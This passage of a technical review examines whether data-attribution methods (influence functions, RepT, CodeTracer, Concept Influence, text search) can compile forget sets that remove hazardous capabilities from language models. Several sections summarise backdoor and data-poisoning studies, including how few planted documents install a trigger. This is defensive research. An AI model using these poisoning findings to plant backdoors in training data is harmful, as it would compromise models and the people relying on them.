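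The LDS is also an easier test than what a developer faces. It removes documents at random, whereas a forget set would remove many documents that affect the same skill in the same direction, and the straight-line approximation could be much worse for that kind of removal. A method can also score well on the LDS by ranking the effects of removals correctly, even if it gets their sizes wrong. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far from the right order of magnitude that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. Developers therefore can't use these predictions to compile a causally complete forget set, because they can't apply a threshold to scores with no reliable scale.

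### Whether influence functions work on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. In one experiment, they fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights each on a mixture of ordinary questions and 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested whether attribution methods could trace a harmful response back to the harmful examples. Three gradient-based methods usually ranked a harmful example first when half the examples were harmful. When only 8% were harmful, they did so at most 7.3% of the time for the Llama-2 model, while a much simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of the texts did so 97.7% of the time.

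Even the simpler method would have left gaps in a forget set, because a method can reliably find one responsible document and still miss most of the others. For Mistral, the other model, it ranked a harmful example first 96% of the time, but the top 20 places contained only 16.1% of the harmful examples on average.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the damping term dominates the Hessian. If the error is nearly flat in most directions, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the influence function reduces to a comparison of gradients. That holds only where the curvature is small compared with λ, so the directions with the most curvature could still matter. The second is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The third is that changes in the weights do not correspond to changes in behaviour, since harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights about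 the same distance but only the harmful data made the model comply with harmful requests. This last argument seems weak, because the influence function also depends on the direction of the movement, and movements of equal length can have quite different effects on f.

The experiments tested approximations that take little compute and did not include EK-FAC. They also relied on the assumption that the harmful examples must be the most influential ones, although other text might also have contributed to the harmful response. MAGIC's later results suggest that the derivative itself predicts the effects of small random removals very well, at least in fine-tuning, so much of the failure probably comes from the approximations.

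In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify one specific cause. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the usual training error on that token is proportional to 1 − p. When the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the word that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's gradient, and hundreds of irrelevant words can outweigh it. Yu and colleagues removed the factor of 1 − p and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. On facts invented for the test, these changes raised the share of source documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. Comparing internal representations, which worked for Li and colleagues, did badly in the same tests, so it isn't reliable either.

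### From one answer to a capability

All of these methods attribute a single measurement, but a hazardous capability shows up across many questions. Suppose a query set contains k questions with measurements f₁ to f_k, and let F be their average. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, it follows that

I(z, F) = (1/k) Σ I(z, f_q)

A document's influence on the whole query set is exactly the mean of its influences on the separate questions, so averaging adds no error. If the influence function predicts the effects of retraining poorly, the average will also predict them poorly.

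*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) shows that one backward pass through training can measure every document's influence on any weighted combination of questions. A single pass would therefore give each document's influence on the average over WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, instead of one pass per question. This makes MAGIC much more practical for studying a capability than the compute it needs per question suggests.

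Separate influences still show which questions a document helps with. Chen and colleagues propose two successors to MAGIC that estimate them from a limited number of passes, MAGE (unrelated to the system of that name that writes forget sets) and SPELL. MAGE is designed to reproduce the whole table of influences, so it concentrates on questions where the influences are large, while SPELL weights every question equally. With 500 test questions, 100 passes and a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, SPELL reached an LDS of 0.55 and MAGE 0.43. Using all 500 passes gave 0.995, so limiting the passes to 100 reduced accuracy considerably.

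The averaging rule holds only if nobody changes the scores first. TrackStar's last step, which rescales every gradient to length one, is enough to break it. Suppose, leaving out the Hessian, that three questions have the gradients (6, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and that documents A and B push the weights in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 2). The scores are inner products:

| Document and method | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
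|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original gradients | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| B, original gradients | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A, rescaled gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B, rescaled gradients | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

A ranks first with the original gradients, and B ranks first after rescaling. Rescaling stops a few unusual documents from appearing at the top of every list, and someone who cares about breadth might prefer the second ranking. But the rescaled average no longer estimates the change in F.

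Top-k lists break the rule in another way. Researchers commonly pool the top-attributed documents for each question. Suppose three documents each contribute 10 to a different one of three questions and nothing to the other two, while a fourth contributes 6 to all three. The fourth has the highest average, 6 compared with 3.3, but a list of the top document for each question omits it. General material, such as the cipher example's schoolbook chapter on letter frequencies, seems particularly likely to be left out this way.

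Pass/fail accuracy cannot be used for f. A tiny change in the weights almost never turns a wrong answer into a right one, so the gradient of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere. Researchers use a smooth substitute, usually the probability of the correct answer, but this can rank documents differently than accuracy would. One document might raise that probability from 0.6 to 0.7 on a hundred questions the model already gets right, while another raises it on a single question just enough for the correct answer to overtake the best wrong one. The first document has far more influence on the average probability, but only the second changes accuracy. This matters when judging whether a forget set is sufficient, because that judgment depends on a pass mark.

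The choice of questions also determines which documents a search can find. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) observe in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that a benchmark samples one facet of a capability and does not define it, and that attribution has little signal to use when a model's accuracy is close to chance. Factual biology questions may never lead to the documents that taught a model to troubleshoot an experiment. Flaws in the questions can also affect the result. Answer length gives away the answers to many of WMDP's biology questions, so some of the influential documents might have taught the model about multiple-choice tests.

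### Replacing the answers with a direction inside the model

Measuring something inside the model can make the estimate depend less on the wording of particular answers. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations, and researchers can sometimes find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) take such a direction v at some layer and replace the measurement f with the strength of the activations along v, leaving the rest of the influence function unchanged. The calculation still needs test inputs to produce the activations, so the choice of questions still matters, though less than before.

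Kowal and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure program code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and used a direction for "evil" to rank the examples. They retrained the model on different parts of the ranking and had another language model rate how evil the results were from 0 to 100. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset produced a score of only about 1, while training on just the most influential examples produced a score about ten times as high. Harmless examples in a mixture can therefore hide the effect that a minority of the documents would have on their own.

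In these tests, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced bad behaviour more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. The advantage was less clear on a real collection of conversations, where Concept Influence did slightly worse when the researchers kept very little of the data and better when they kept more than 10%. Ordinary influence functions can give high scores to irrelevant text. For one test answer about taking revenge that mentioned legal and commercial details in passing, the highest-scoring training text concerned subjects such as legal terms and tax relief.

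Simplified versions of Concept Influence are also much faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, excluding the time needed to approximate the Hessian. A version that only compares each example's activations with v took 57 seconds. However, this shortcut became much less reliable when the training examples were unlike the test questions, and on a dataset of faulty mathematics solutions it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The missing part of a forget set is likely to contain documents that are similarly unlike the test questions.

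All the experiments used fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues also did not test technical skills with many parts, which a single direction may capture less well than a trait such as "evil".

### Regions of the corpus and single documents

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a search of a pretraining corpus for the sources of a capability, a subject Matlin and colleagues call "capability provenance". They used OLMo3-7B, an open model with a published training corpus of about 1.26 billion distinct documents. They sorted web pages and other scanned documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins, such as question-and-answer forums about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per bin, nearly 5.7 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar on four benchmarks. Two test reasoning, SocialIQA about everyday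 social situations and ARC-Challenge about science. The other two test knowledge, using the social-science and the science and technology questions from MMLU, a broad exam. The project took about 37,000 hours of processor time.

Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's average scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while the other three benchmarks had correlations of at least 0.53 with one another. Technical documentation had the most positive influence on those three. Customer support was the strongest format for SocialIQA, and texts about literature and social life also helped. A query set about social-science knowledge would therefore have led to quite different parts of the corpus from one about social reasoning, although both concern people and society.

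Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check whether the scores reflected real dependence. Within each topic, they made the model forget the documents that scored highest for a benchmark and, in a separate run, randomly chosen documents. This is a demanding test because the scores have to add information beyond a document's topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage on SocialIQA. The difference was weak on MMLU's science questions, where it was significant in one statistical test but not another, and it was not significant on MMLU's social-science questions. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents was typically slightly less damaging than forgetting random ones. So for three of the four benchmarks, there was little or no evidence that the scores could identify the important documents within a topic.

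Matlin and colleagues had warned that scores for single documents are too noisy to support claims on their own, because they depend on the approximations used to compute them, leave out interactions between documents and are inconsistent across tasks. They therefore averaged the scores over bins. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is a hundred times smaller than the error in a single score, so a difference between two bins can be clear even when no single document in either stands out. Averaging does not remove errors that affect every document in a bin in the same way.

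A forget set has to list individual documents, but the average bin in the sorted part of the corpus holds about 1.9 million of them. Deleting a whole bin would remove a great deal of harmless text and still miss documents in other bins that contributed to the capability. The bins also leave out about 13% of the corpus, made up of collections of program code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, because the categories were designed for the web. Those collections are among the first places a developer would want to search for the sources of a hazardous capability in biology or computer security.

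## Testing attribution on data planted for the purpose

Nobody has a list of the documents that taught a model its biology, so there is no answer key for checking an attribution method's results. Experimenters can create one by planting documents in the training data that teach a behaviour the model would otherwise lack. They then know which documents are responsible and can calculate precision, the share of returned documents that were planted, and recall, the share of planted documents that were returned. If a search returns 100 documents and 50 of them belong to a planted set of 200, its precision is 50% and its recall is 25%, which is a miss rate of 75%. Recall usually matters more for a forget set, because wrongly including a document removes some harmless knowledge, while missing one may leave the model with the hazardous skill.

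Many of these experiments plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

### Tracing a backdoor through the model's activations

In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that influence functions mostly fail on language models. Their later paper, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), proposes an alternative called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. RepT takes two measurements of each training example at one layer of the model. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the error with respect to the activations where the response begins, which indicates how those activations would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two into a signature and ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the bad output.

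For the backdoor test, the researchers took 5,000 ordinary instructions with answers and poisoned 250 of them (5%). Three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on this mixture, responded to the trigger more than 99% of the time, while models fine-tuned on clean data never did. The researchers then counted the poisoned examples in the top 250 of each method's ranking. Precision and recall are equal here because the list is as long as the planted set. RepT scored between 99.7% and 99.9%, and the gradient-based methods scored between 4.2% and 7.7%. Picking examples at random would score 5%.

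Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how similar the poisoned and clean examples were. A gradient over the weights spreads the effect of one example across billions of numbers, so a small difference between two texts is easily lost. These gradients also tend to be larger for short responses, which can raise an example's rank regardless of its content. RepT uses only the point where the prompt ends and the response begins, and it became less accurate when the researchers pooled all the tokens instead.

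RepT measures similarity and does not estimate how the model would behave without a given training document. Similarity works for the backdoor because all 250 responsible examples share a trigger and a change of tone. The planted questions varied more in a test with false facts, such as the claim that the symbol for silver is Na. RepT ranked between 88% and 98% of the 100 false examples in its top 100. Gradient-based methods did better than they had on the backdoor, but none found more than 53%.

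A third test used 250 harmful examples among 5,000. Of the ten examples ranked highest by LESS, a gradient-based method, 90% to 98% were harmful. But its top 250 contained only 24% to 29% of the harmful examples, so a forget set made from that top 250 would have missed more than 70% of the harmful ones.

### From a bad output to the files behind it

Shawn Shan and colleagues developed a way to trace poisoning attacks on neural networks in *Poison Forensics* (2022), starting from an observed failure and working back to the training data. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, apply the same idea to models that complete program code. They fine-tuned a model on 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 planted files that taught it to write insecure code. Their system, CodeTracer, starts from one insecure completion:

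1. A separate language model describes the unsafe logic in a form that ignores names and layout.
2. A search compares the unsafe code with every training file and keeps the 500 closest.
3. The language model judges whether each of the 500 files contains the same unsafe logic.

CodeTracer missed 0% to 3% of the planted files across eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code. The 2022 method missed 17% to 89% on the same tests. Gao and colleagues explain that methods based on clustering fail when poisoned code looks benign. In one test, CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files in a set of 80,000, so about two thirds of the files it flagged were harmless.

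CodeTracer is essentially a very good search by content, and it works because the planted files contain the same unsafe logic as the output. It never examines the trained model's weights or activations.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter that uses the model's gradients. Tracing long harmful answers directly gave poor results because they contain so much ordinary language. Instead, the researchers had a classifier pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, checked these by hand, and ranked the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient matched those of the confirmed cases. They mixed unsafe conversations from one of two sources into about 41,600 ordinary ones. With 97 conversations from ToxicChat, a collection of real user exchanges, the 100 top-ranked examples left out 46% or 47% of the unsafe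 ones, depending on the model. With 65 from XSTest-Response, a set of responses to purpose-written test prompts, the miss rate was 14% to 20%. When the researchers planted gender bias in biographies instead, the filter missed more than half of the planted examples.

Two filters that missed the same share of unsafe examples produced models that differed in safety. On XSTest-Response, Pan and colleagues' attribution filter and the content classifier Llama Guard each found 86.4% of the unsafe examples, missing about nine. A Llama model retrained without the examples Llama Guard flagged still answered 10 of 20 harmful test prompts, as many as before filtering. Retraining without the examples the attribution filter flagged reduced that to one. Random variation between training runs could explain part of the difference, and the filters may have removed different harmless examples, including refusals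 that teach a model to be safe. The attribution filter may also have found the more influential unsafe examples, which recall can't show because it counts every document equally.

### Removing a property from natural text

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built an attribution test with known answers without planting any data. They chose properties already present in ordinary text and filtered out the sentences that showed them. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. If only the full model handled a test sentence correctly, it had presumably learned the property from the removed sentences. The researchers then checked whether influence scores identified those sentences. The models were small, GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

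The table gives the best share of relevant sentences among the ten highest-ranked, for the largest models tested.

| Property | Example | Relevant sentences in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that usually need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
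| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

Even these scores depended on having a nearly identical wrong version of each correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the wrong one. For reflexives and words that need a negative, influence on the correct version alone was not enough. Someone tracing a real capability would rarely have a matching wrong version to compare against.

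Many of the apparent mistakes were reasonable. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". BM25, the word-matching formula, found reflexives perfectly because a search for "himself" returns sentences that contain "himself". A method can therefore score perfectly on the answer key while ignoring how the model learned. When the most consistent influence method was applied to the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned both of the things the fact connected, and 66% mentioned just one.

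The factual tests also cast doubt on the answer key itself, because removing the sentences that appeared to teach a fact often did not stop a model from producing it. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one. The model trained on the full Wikipedia corpus recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported. The model trained on the filtered corpus lost 261 of those but still recalled about 400, or 60%. Some probably survived because the filter missed unusual names, and others because the model could guess the answer from related text.

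These results measure precision only in the top ten places. If thousands of sentences show a property, even a perfect top ten has a recall well below 1%. The researchers also trained each model only once. They chose properties that seemed likely to depend on particular sentences, so more diffuse abilities could be harder to trace.

### How many missed documents would be harmless

The importance of a 3% miss rate depends on how many documents it leaves behind. The best evidence on this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to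 produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of planted documents, and their share of the corpus made little difference.

This makes it possible to calculate the recall a search would need. If a corpus contains M responsible documents and a model can safely train on h of them, then the search must find at least

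recall = 1 − h/M

The table uses h = 100, the number that failed in these experiments, and h = 10, a more cautious assumption.

| Responsible documents in the corpus | Recall needed if 100 are harmless | Recall needed if 10 are harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

A fixed recall target therefore makes little sense. A search that misses 3% of the responsible documents leaves more than 100 in the corpus once there are about 3,300 of them, while a search that misses 47% leaves that many once there are about 210.

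The calculation assumes that the developer retrains without the documents the search found and that the missed documents are no more potent than the rest. It also assumes that the missed documents are spread randomly through training, as in the main experiments. Timing can matter because further training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor in Souly and colleagues' smaller tests.

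The figure of 100 leaves little margin. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the backdoor began to appear in the two largest models after they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents. The calculation counts each document once, but developers often repeat data. Beam trained on its distinct tokens about 1.7 times on average, so 100 missed documents would amount to about 170 exposures. The study did not test whether repeating a document has as much effect as adding a new one.

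The weakest assumption is that other behaviours need similar numbers of documents. Gao and colleagues' attacks worked with only 20 files in fine-tuning, and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of about 91% with 90 fine-tuning examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted a more complex behaviour in fine-tuning, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a behaviour for models that carry out tasks, and the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts even with 50,000 planted documents in pretraining. The number of documents that is harmless thus ranges from below 20 to above 50,000, and nobody has measured it for a hazardous capability. There may be no sharp threshold, because documents that each teach a different part of a skill could add to it gradually.

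### From planted data to natural capabilities

A method that finds nearly all the planted documents can be expected to find nearly all the sources of a natural capability only if the two kinds of document are alike in the ways that affect how easy they are to find. There are at least four reasons to doubt that they are.

Experimenters usually produce planted documents from one recipe or take them from one collection, so the documents are similar and finding one makes the others easier to recognise. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their unsafe examples were homogeneous and that real ones are likely to be more varied. Their filter missed far more of the real user conversations than of the responses to purpose-written prompts, and RepT was less accurate on varied questions about false facts than on examples with a shared trigger. Both results are consistent with variety making the search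 harder, though other differences between the datasets may have contributed. The sources of a laboratory skill could include textbooks, forum posts and program code, with little wording in common.

Most planted data is also added near the end of training. RepT, CodeTracer and Pan and colleagues' filter all searched fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. CodeTracer still worked when Gao and colleagues raised the number of clean files to 8 million, so size alone doesn't necessarily prevent a search by content from working. Gradient-based methods are also harder to apply to pretraining data because they usually compute gradients on the finished model, whose weights may have changed greatly since it was trained on the document.

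In a backdoor experiment, the responsible documents are concentrated in the planted set. The trigger does nothing without them, so the list of planted documents is close to a list of causes. Natural capabilities may depend on much other text, as Sindlinger and colleagues found even for simple facts. Tests on planted data can therefore overstate an attribution method's accuracy, but they can also understate it. If an ordinary document helped produce the behaviour, an accurate method should return it, but this would be scored as an error because the document wasn't planted.

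A backdoor is tied to one trigger, so a single bad output reveals most of what to search for. No single output reveals as much about a hazardous capability, so the search depends on how well the query set covers the skill.

Planted tests are still useful. A complete forget set would have to include any small, concentrated group of documents that can produce the capability alone, and planted data tests whether a method can find such a group under favourable conditions. If the method misses most of the planted documents, as the gradient-based methods did in the backdoor test, there is little reason to trust a claim that it has found everything in a larger and more varied corpus. It could still help find diffuse sources, provided another method covers the concentrated ones. Success on planted data is best treated as necessary but not sufficient for a claim of completeness, because a method can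 succeed by recognising a shared trigger or a familiar piece of code without being able to find general material that contributes to a skill.

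## Removing documents and retraining to see whether the capability goes

Planted data comes with an answer key, but a capability that a model picked up from ordinary text does not. Researchers can still check a list of suspect documents by deleting them, training the model again and seeing whether the capability goes. This tests directly whether a forget set is sufficient. The procedure has four steps:

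1. Rank the training documents by how much they appear to contribute to the capability.
2. Remove the top k documents.
3. Retrain on the rest, with the same starting weights and the same data order.
4. Give the original and retrained models the same test.

### What to compare the result with

The score can fall even if the ranking is poor, because removing any k documents gives the model less to learn from and usually fewer training steps. A careful experiment therefore includes a control model retrained without k random documents. Another control, retrained without k documents on the same topic chosen regardless of rank, shows whether the ranking adds anything beyond topic.

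Suppose a model scores 60 on a biology test. Retrained without the 10,000 top-ranked documents, it scores 48. It scores 58 without 10,000 random documents, and 49 without 10,000 random biology documents. Of the 12 points lost by removing the top-ranked documents, 2 come from having less data, 9 from losing biology text of any kind, and 1 from removing the top-ranked documents rather than other biology documents. Same-topic controls are rare. Matlin and colleagues used one when they tested influence scores within topics, but they used unlearning instead of retraining.

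Chance variation can easily hide a difference of a few points. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated the same stretch of training with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They put this down to splitting the work across many processors. In their experiments, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 6.5 percentage points. If it is 5 points and each condition has three runs, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

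5 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.1 points

so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance. With 50 runs per condition, the standard error falls to 1 point.

If removing the top k documents reduces a capability no more than removing k random ones, the ranking may be wrong. The ranking may also be right, but enough similar material may remain further down the list to teach the same thing. Or the model may have acquired the capability at an earlier stage of training that nobody searched, or the test may be too noisy to detect the difference. When a capability survives, removing those documents was not enough to eliminate it, but they may still have contributed to it. Trying the same method on planted data helps to check whether the ranking is wrong.

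### Deleting the documents with the highest influence

Influence scores are most accurate when the outcome is how well a model predicts a particular passage. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced a way to compress stored gradients so that influence estimates remain practical for large models. To test it, they trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on 1,024 passages, then retrained it without each of 50 passages in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out the noise, for a total of 2,550 runs. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. That is well above chance, but too weak to decide whether an individual document belongs on a list of those responsible.

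Removing documents in groups had clearer effects. Li and colleagues took a corpus of 232,585 passages and deleted either the 25% ranked most helpful for predicting a test passage or the 25% ranked least helpful. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose by 13.1 after the first deletion and fell by 4.2 after the second. Deletion also shortens training, so comparing either model with the original would be misleading. But both deletions shortened training equally, so the gap of 17.3 between them reflects which passages were removed. The experiment covered only ten test passages.

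The same kind of score did much worse on a general behaviour. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the training examples that most influenced toxic completions. They then retrained from scratch without those examples. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21%.

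Coalson and colleagues blame the scores, which can be high because of punctuation and common words unrelated to toxicity. A single score per document can also miss a few toxic lines in a long harmless page. Their method subtracts each text's influence on harmless completions, scores individual tokens, and trains the model to make the worst tokens less likely. It reduced toxicity by up to a factor of ten. However, because the method trains the model against those tokens instead of deleting them, this result doesn't show that deletion would have been enough.

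Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), compared filtering with removing random examples. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They ranked the examples using four methods: EK-FAC, a comparison of activations, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations), and a language model that read each example. Removing the top 10% or 25% rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing random examples did, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use such wording any less.

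The same methods did much better on planted data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model behave badly on other subjects too. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained after each removal.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
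|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0.0% |

Removing examples at random reduced the misaligned answers by about a quarter, so without that control EK-FAC would have looked much more useful than it was. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad examples than comparing activations did, but left twice as many misaligned answers. As in Pan and colleagues' tests, the share of bad examples found was a poor predictor of how many misaligned answers remained, though chance may have played a part.

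The failure on natural behaviours probably had more to do with where the behaviours came from. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still showed most of them. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act as an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning data could bring this out. Refusal, however, didn't appear after training on code alone, and it returned when they added back the examples ranked highest for it. If they are right, even a perfect search of the fine-tuning data would miss the sources of most of these behaviours.

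Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from their training data, but the model used bold text as often as before. A reader of their post disputed this result, reporting a quick replication in which removing bold from the right data did reduce its use. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influential examples matter in ways that deleting them doesn't reveal. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by its influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight in training, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers, and did the same to random examples. Deleting and reweighting had small, erratic effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting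 had large effects in the intended direction, and these were larger for influential examples than for random ones.

They found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the original model had a safety score of 0.841. Deleting the examples with the most positive influence on refusal lowered the score to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the influential examples to comply with requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when random examples were rewritten the same way.

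Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can identify good examples to intervene on even when removing those examples has little effect. This could help change a model's behaviour, but it is little help in compiling a forget set. Rewriting an example adds new material, so the result doesn't show that the original answer was a source of the behaviour.

### Replacing the documents a text search finds

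Nadkarni and colleagues used text search to look for the sources of factual knowledge in OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and saved checkpoints. For each of three exams, they picked questions that the model first answered correctly at one checkpoint and continued to answer correctly later. They searched for documents relevant to each question with either BM25, the word-matching formula, or DPR, which compares numerical representations of a question and a text. They then returned to the previous checkpoint, replaced up to 1,000 of the most relevant documents per question with unrelated ones, and retrained up to the checkpoint where the model had first answered correctly. In total, they replaced between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents in that stretch of training.

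The table shows accuracy on the selected questions. The last column is the score for always choosing the most common answer.

| Model and exam | Original data | Without BM25 documents | Without DPR documents | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion weights, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
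| 7 billion weights, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion weights, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7 billion weights, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

The first column shows the noise from retraining. The researchers selected only questions that the original model had answered correctly, but retraining on exactly the same data gave only 78% to 90% accuracy on them. Without this comparison, a reader would have attributed up to 22 points of ordinary variation to the missing documents.

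Even the better search method, BM25, closed only 22% to 66% of the gap between the retrained model and the baseline. In exploratory tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference.

Nadkarni and colleagues saw the same thing with simple facts, such as the capital of France. When they replaced every document that mentioned both terms in a fact (here, "Paris" and "France"), accuracy on those facts was still 31 to 67 points above the baseline. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, the model learned none of the facts, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

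They offer several explanations for what survived. The model may have relied partly on text from before the stretch they edited. It may also have connected facts across several documents, none of which would look relevant alone. Or the searches may have missed documents that stated the answer. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it does show that a long list of obviously relevant documents from one stretch of training can fall well short of a sufficient forget set.

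### Filtering a whole subject before training

Developers can also remove a subject from the data before training begins. A model trained on the filtered data is the reference model in a deletion guarantee, so these experiments count as removal tests. They are the largest such tests on anything close to dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They built the blocklist for their two filters by having a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They trained the classifier that reviews flagged documents on about 198,000 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1% of the computation used for model training.

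Both versions of the filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training and differed only in the last phase. The researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved. Each model therefore trained on the same number of tokens and a similar amount of science, so a lower score could not be due to less training. The models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

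The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it answered about half of WMDP's public biology questions correctly. When answers were scored separately, the filtered models' scores fell to chance. That drop is much larger than the usual variation between runs, so the lack of a control with randomly removed documents matters less here than in the fine-tuning experiments.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on the WMDP papers themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps. All the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as resistant, but do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text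 didn't bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a subject. This suggests the filtered models had never learned most of the material, since hidden knowledge should have returned more easily.

The filtered models could still use the material when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the model had also been fine-tuned on the papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers without a model, so the model might add little. But it might still help someone who can find a paper but can't understand it.

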